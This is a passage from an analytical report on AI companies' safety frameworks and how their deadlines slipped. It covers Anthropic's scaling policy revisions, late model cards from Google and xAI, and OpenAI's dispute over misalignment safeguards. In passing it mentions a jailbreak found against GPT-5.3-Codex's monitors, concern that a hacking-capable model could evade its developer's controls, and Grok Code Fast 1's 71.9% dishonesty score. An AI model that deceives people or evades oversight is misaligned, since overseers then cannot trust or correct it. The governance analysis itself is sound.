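The planning fallacy may explain the delay, since some of the work in the August version could easily have taken longer than expected. xAI had worked with outside experts, including biosecurity specialists, to identify five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where its models should withhold help. It had also built filters to detect questions about those steps and developed its own set of test questions. But the draft let xAI be counted among the companies that had published frameworks around the time of the summit, whether or not the update followed on schedule. This was also xAI's first framework, so it had no record of its own to ignore when it set the deadline, and the document's introduction gives no reason for the delay.

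xAI did have a new version ready when the law required one. The framework from xAI (2025) dated 30 December complies, according to the company, with California's Senate Bill 53, which was about to take effect and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. xAI (2026) followed it with a version effective from 30 June. One company's record can't show that the threat of a fine made the difference, especially as xAI had a much more complete text to start from by then.

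### Did the deadline produce rushed documents?

The shared deadline almost certainly affected when companies published. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, METR described only three detailed policies among the sixteen signatories. Five companies then published in the week before the Paris summit, at overrun ratios between 0.97 and 1.00, and xAI's draft probably appeared on the summit's opening day. After the deadline passed, METR found no thirteenth framework between March and December 2025.

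Companies that would have published anyway may have held their frameworks until the summit to get more attention. If so, the deadline changed when frameworks were published but not how many. However, if so many companies were planning to publish regardless, at least a few would probably have missed the summit and published in the following months.

It is harder to say whether the rush produced thin documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving vague wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

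Grouping these scores by date of publication gives a rough test.

| First published | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 29% |
| Between Seoul and February 2025 | Magic, Naver | 10.5% |
| In the week before the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| After the deadline, or unclear | xAI (August version), Nvidia | 16% |

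The frameworks from the final week scored worse than the three that existed before Seoul, but better than those of Magic and Naver, which seem to have published well before the deadline. The comparison with Magic and Naver counts against the idea that haste made the documents thin. The three companies with earlier frameworks had also revised them since first publishing them, and had more experience testing for dangerous capabilities. There are only twelve frameworks, and SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped to write G42's. Leaving that one out lowers the final week's average to 16%.

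The standard was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. But they also found that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most of the frameworks therefore fall well short of even the industry's own best practice. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which is close to the commitment in paragraph II.

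Companies have also weakened frameworks that they delivered on time. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had conditions for halting development and deployment. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, said all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text permits changes if companies explain them publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. Mistral, which had published no framework, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

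### The White House commitments had no date

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights, helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly on what models can do. They had no deadline, but the White House said the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately".

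Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on a question if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitment, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024 did not count.

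The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. These low scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of bad security, because companies have good reasons to keep security measures private and had not promised to publish them. Some of the signatories also do little model development of their own.

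A study like this can score the content of a promise but not delay, because the overrun ratio needs a promised date and there is none here. Taking "immediately" literally would have made every company late within a day. Choosing a cut-off date doesn't solve the problem either, because companies signed at different times. By the end of 2024, the first seven signatories had had about seventeen months, but Apple had had only five. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, but they included the largest developers, so the extra time may not be the reason. A cut-off date also gives the same mark to a company that acted within a week of signing, one that acted in the last week of December 2024, and one that was already doing the work before it signed.

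Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as completing them, and suggest requiring each company to report what it has done, for example six months after signing. The governments at Seoul did set a date, so companies' timing can be measured against it. Microsoft was two days early and Mistral was at least 294 days late.

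## Anthropic's safeguards tied to model capabilities

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its main deadlines had no dates; the safeguards for each level had to be ready before Anthropic trained or deployed a model with the matching capabilities.

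Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", a central clause that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic also said that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the conditions for going beyond that level, at ASL-4.

### How a capability sets the date

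Nobody could know in 2023 when these deadlines would fall, because they depended on how fast Anthropic's models improved. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 81 times today's effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency. The capability would arrive in two years if effective compute grew ninefold a year, but in one year if it grew 81-fold. Both growth rates come from a footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where they illustrate a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

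Safeguards that take 18 months to build would be six months early if a model reached the capability threshold in 24 months and six months late if it did so in 12, even though the safety team worked equally fast in both cases. In the faster case, Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to hold the model back for six months. But a developer in that position can instead decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, accept a weaker safeguard or rewrite the rule.

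### ASL-3: ready on time, to a narrower standard

The ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's policy log (Anthropic, 2026) describes the safeguards the company planned. Anthropic would check customers before letting them use a model with looser filters. Classifiers, smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, would scan users' questions and the model's answers in real time. Anthropic would then monitor usage more slowly and thoroughly, and would have a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). To protect the model's weights from theft, it would plant fake weights to expose intruders and require several people to approve access to the real ones.

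On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also said that few employees would be capable of stealing them. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it only when the standard was about to take effect. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, has said that some colleagues took ASL-3 to mean that even technical staff with authorised access couldn't steal the weights.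 He thought that goal was unrealistic in the time available.

The ASL-3 promise therefore counts as on time but reduced in scope. The policy seems to have sped up the work. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, because the task needed help from many teams with other priorities. The public goal made it harder for those teams to put the work off.

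### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short.

- It finished its latest round of dangerous-capability tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
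- Tests in one field were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin between current models and the danger threshold.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay gives an overrun ratio of about 1.03, and the company said it had used the time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Under the new limit, the same tests would have been almost three months early.

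A much larger lapse became public in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

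Since October 2024 the policy had allowed looser filters for internal use, testing and trusted users if access controls and monitoring took their place. In this case the monitoring was missing, and outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers whom ASL-3 is meant to stop.

Anthropic later used a model to search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. The search therefore found little sign of serious misuse, but the ASL-3 safeguards were incomplete for their first eleven months. In February 2026, while they were still incomplete, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its models helping people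 make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

### ASL-4: a definition that never arrived

On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the promise would add "unnecessary complexity", because dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into levels. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

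The same update delivered part of what Anthropic had promised. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and it split the threshold for automated AI research in two. But Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using ASLs to set future requirements, saying that fixed lists of controls were "overly rigid". The promise to define ASL-4 in advance is classed as abandoned.

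Karnofsky's account suggests why ASL-4 was harder than ASL-3. Staff generally understood it to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years. The work had also lost the urgency of ASL-3. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline came late.

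Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, has said these requirements came from an abstract judgement about what would keep risk low. They were not a forecast of what Anthropic could build. He assumed at the time that companies would object to anything unachievable. Nobody had based the plan on how long comparable work had taken, which was also true of OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment.

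### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 replaced the old structure on 24 February 2026. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, but turned most of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. These include security meant to stop states from stealing model weights, roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The company also dropped its general commitment to pause and introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that have target dates but are "not hard commitments".

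Two narrower promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgement of what its competitors are doing, and the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to judge this.

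Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025, put more weight on flaws in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but he expected the pressure to grow.

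Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected other companies to treat a pause as a false alarm and an opportunity to get ahead. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and thought that public embarrassment at missing them would still motivate staff.

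### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that it did. People had relied on the pause commitment when deciding whether to support or work for Anthropic, and he thinks dropping it will make it harder to trust future promises from Anthropic and between companies and governments. His main evidence is employees' statements about the policy. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

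According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger replied that he was describing where the policy's lines were and never promised that they wouldn't move. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

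The old policy also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed this whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment was therefore conditional on a competitor acting first, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold and still continue.

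Williams and Freund初 viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They compared three choices for a company that could not finish its safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and be tempted to play down the risk it was adding, or openly drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place.

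Williams and Freund were also concerned that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk, and other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Another concern was that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models.

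Mowshowitz agrees that openly dropping a promise is better than quietly breaking it later. The disagreement is mostly about whether Anthropic should have made the promise and whether it should face consequences for withdrawing it. The pause commitment counts as abandoned because Anthropic withdrew it and kept only the two narrower promises. Before withdrawing it, Anthropic never said that it had reached a point where the old policy required a pause.

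### Where the pressure fell

The changelogs show that Anthropic has eased its policy in each of the three ways available to a developer that doesn't want to hold back a model.

| Effective date | Change | What gave way | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically | Threshold | This level of ability doesn't need ASL-3 |
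| 15 October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Rule | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level in advance | Rule | Capabilities don't come in levels |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Safeguard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk |
| 24 February 2026 | Lower threshold for automated AI research removed, pause commitment dropped | Threshold and rule | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
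| 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research requires signs that progress will keep accelerating | Threshold | The threshold is meant to capture AI rapidly improving itself |

The table leaves out changes that made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk assessments. Any of the changes in the table may have been justified on its merits, but several came shortly before the old wording would have required something difficult. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company makes it hard to attribute that timing to coincidence.

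The clearest case is automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

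Anthropic did much of the work the threshold would have required. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would act harmfully on their own. They described the report as practice for the policy's future requirements. The company published a similar report on Opus 4.6 with its February statement.

Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April to clarify that it referred to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

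In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed the effect in current ones.

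Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect a model that crossed a very similar threshold against state-backed thieves, or else pause. Less than nine months after dropping that rule, the company could make the announcement without having to do either. This fits both Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once candour had less serious consequences and the critics' fear that the company would drop the rule just before it was needed.

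Anthropic has since chosen to hold models back, although no rule required it to. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. It is too early to say whether this pause meets his condition, and the pause applies to general release rather than to all development.

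### A Risk Report every three to six months

Version 3.0 also set a deadline that outsiders can check. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report would assess the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the dangers.

The first report came out with version 3.0 in February 2026, and the second on 14 August. The second came 171 days after 24 February, ten days before the six-month limit, which gives an overrun ratio of 0.94. It was on time, but near the end of a generous range. Between the two reports, Anthropic also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the company met the schedule without counting that update.

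Anthropic had made the second report easier to finish. Under the February wording, a report had to cover every model that was publicly available when the report came out. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, let the company choose a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for the August report, which covered the period to 15 July. It said the change would help it meet a high standard of thoroughness without adding last-minute developments. The same update reduced the minimum audience for the unredacted report from all staff with regular security clearance to 200 employees.

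In its second report, Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The third report is due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027.

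## Safety reports and tests due when a model is released

Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every few months, but many other safety promises are due only when the developer releases a model. The developer promises that by then it will have published a safety report, completed certain tests or put a safeguard in place. The report is usually a model card or system card, which describes the model's abilities and limitations and how the developer tested it for dangers.

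The promise to publish such reports dates from the White House commitments of July 2023. Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google and the other signatories agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and later at the Seoul summit.

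These promises link the report to the release but don't require both to appear on the same day. Same-day publication is an industry custom, so a company that publishes the report a month late can still claim to have kept its promise, even though people have been using the model without the report for that month.

If a report is missing when a model is released, the developer may have finished the tests but been slow to publish the results, which is ordinary slippage. It may also not have done the tests, or may believe that it never promised them. Outsiders often can't tell on release day which explanation is correct.

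The number of days late is more informative here than the overrun ratio. Google made its White House promise about 20 months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a report three weeks late has a ratio of about 1.04, as if Google had been writing it the whole time.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card after three weeks

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), and advertised it as its most capable model yet. It published no model card that day. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

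Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. An AI governance expert interviewed for *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google wrote in the card that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the model's launch.

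In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a "preview", although the public could already use it. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable. Without such a definition, a developer can postpone its deadline by keeping the "preview" label.

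If Google's account of its testing is right, the company published finished work late. The planning fallacy doesn't explain this well, because Google never gave a date that proved too optimistic. It prioritized the launch and intended from the start to publish the detailed report after the preview.

Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all that spring. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it argued was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger on many benchmarks.

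### Deep Think: seven days without a report

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer working on a problem. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results with the update.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a further risk assessment when a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that when the group asked Google about this, a spokesperson first said that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" confirming that the update was safe to launch.

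Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks*, 2026), this time with a model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and Google's pages support the inference. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's update, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists the same score of 84.6% under the new model's name.

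Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the company's framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below the company's warning thresholds for helping to make weapons, manipulating people, automating AI research and undermining human control. It reached the warning threshold for cyberattacks, as its predecessor had, but not the danger level above it. In tests of situational awareness, meaning how well a model understands its own circumstances, it solved three challenges almost every time that no other model had solved consistently.

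According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's position was that the framework did not require new tests for Deep Think, but that the company had run some and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but considered the delay unacceptable.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics were missing the point because a model's ability depends on how much computing power it uses on each question. Anyone willing to spend enough, he thought, could already get better results than Deep Think's from existing models. He suggested that developers test each model as if a user might spend $1,000 on one query. Mowshowitz answered that building a good system for spending that money is hard, so offering one ready-made also increases what people can do. Brown's argument assumed that the update only added computing power to an existing model,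 and it was much weaker once Google revealed a new model.

The safety results therefore came seven days late if the Deep Think update counts as the release. Google's card gives its month of publication but no date for the tests, so it doesn't show whether they came before 12 February. This is either another late publication or a case where Google released the update before assessing it. In April, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the version in force during the dispute. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide when a new version of a model has improved enough to matter.

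### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over one clause

OpenAI had both the safety report and the misuse safeguards for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex ready on time for the model's release on 5 February 2026. The safeguards included automated monitors that screened conversations for help with cyberattacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of forbidden requests.

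The dispute was about protection against the model itself, which was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" (extensive use within the company). The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could evade OpenAI's controls.

The table lists the requirement without conditions, but the column beside it describes the risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

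Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore California law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler all thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, notes that the safeguards might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, adding "it's not clear". The commentary also calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so its author is unlikely to have been making excuses for the company.

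OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is less well supported. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim, though it doesn't prove autonomy, because the centre's experts were guiding the work.

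OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about hacking differently from its uncertainty about long-range autonomy. It classed the model's hacking ability as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It could not rule out long-range autonomy with much confidence either, but in that case it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. Assuming that the model had it would have triggered the safeguards.

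OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not meet the standard in its framework. Under the critics' reading, the misalignment safeguards were late, but under OpenAI's they were not yet due because the triggering event had not occurred. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewording the clause before the release, though critics could still have objected to the weaker rule.

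In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts still doubted OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. OpenAI has since said that it monitors its Astra model for misalignment wherever the model works as an agent, including in training, and can interrupt risky activity. This goes further than the after-the-fact monitoring of February.

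### Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The company had not signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. It did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a report existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

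xAI had still not published a report by 17 July, when Nolan's article came out, so the article gives only a minimum length for the delay. Hendrycks's statement suggests that xAI had done at least some of the work but had not published it. Users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the model's instructions. A safety report might not have revealed this problem, but without one, outsiders couldn't know what xAI had looked for.

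xAI had a report ready for the release of its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, two days before the release announcement quoted in TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. Eight days before that announcement, xAI had published the framework that set its limit for dishonesty on the MASK test at 50%. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded that limit with a rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which quotes the card.

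xAI gave two reasons in the card for releasing the model anyway. The model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could help someone cause harm, and xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater risk when it acts on its own, as a coding agent does.

Gallagher's article omits a clause in the framework which says that for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". This gives xAI some defence, but its example was giving trusted users a model that would help them defend against cyberattacks, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 free through several popular coding tools. The reasons quoted from the card are also about low risk rather than benefits large enough to outweigh the risk.

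xAI ran the test on time, published a result that failed the company's own standard, and released the model anyway. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

| Model | What was due at release | Release | Delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days late |
| Grok 4 | Safety report | July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | Late, censored |
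| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model card | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 2 days early |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Dishonesty rate below 50% | 28 August 2025 | Not met (71.9%) | Late, never delivered for this release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | System card and misuse safeguards | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | On time |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards | 5 February 2026 | Not in place | Late or pending, depending on the reading |
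| Deep Think update | Results of risk tests | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 days late, though Google disputes that tests were due |

These rows can't be used to estimate how often developers are late, because most of the releases attracted attention for what went wrong. They do show that a report can be on time even when a safety condition is broken or disputed.

### What the law now requires

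California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turned the custom of publishing safety reports at release into a legal duty. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

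Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories also give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their riskiest models when they put it on the market. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders may not be able to check whether a company met this deadline.

Both sets of rules leave room for disagreement over what a company must do. Under the California law, a dispute like the one over Deep Think would depend on whether an update is a "substantially modified version". The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would depend on the wording of OpenAI's own framework, which the law makes binding. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called this a low floor because a company can adopt almost any plan and change it later. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI.

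A company can also choose which of its promises become legally binding. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees the law's flexibility as a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which rules would be best.

Google may have become more punctual. It took 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but had one ready when it announced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The law and the criticism in 2025 could both be reasons, but two releases are too few to establish a trend. Google released the Deep Think update six weeks after the law took effect and still didn't publish its safety results until a week later.

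## Anthropic's dated safety goals for 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It accompanied a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic had replaced firmer commitments with public goals. The roadmap initially had eight goals covering security, misuse, alignment and policy, due between 1 April 2026 and 1 July 2027. Calendar dates avoid disagreements between a company and its critics about what counts as a release, which can arise when a safety promise falls due at a model's release.

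At the launch, Anthropic described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its progress openly. For some goals, it stated how confident it was of success. It also keeps a public log of changes, with twelve entries by 19 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the earlier wordings of goals that the company has completed or changed. Outsiders can therefore look up each goal's original date and scope, whereas they had to infer the start date of xAI's three-month plan from a file name and critics' posts.

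### Dates meant to create pressure

In the October version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that many of the goals require different departments to coordinate. It hopes that announcing the goals will be a "forcing function" that makes staff cooperate and prioritize the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the work can require sacrifices from parts of the company and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

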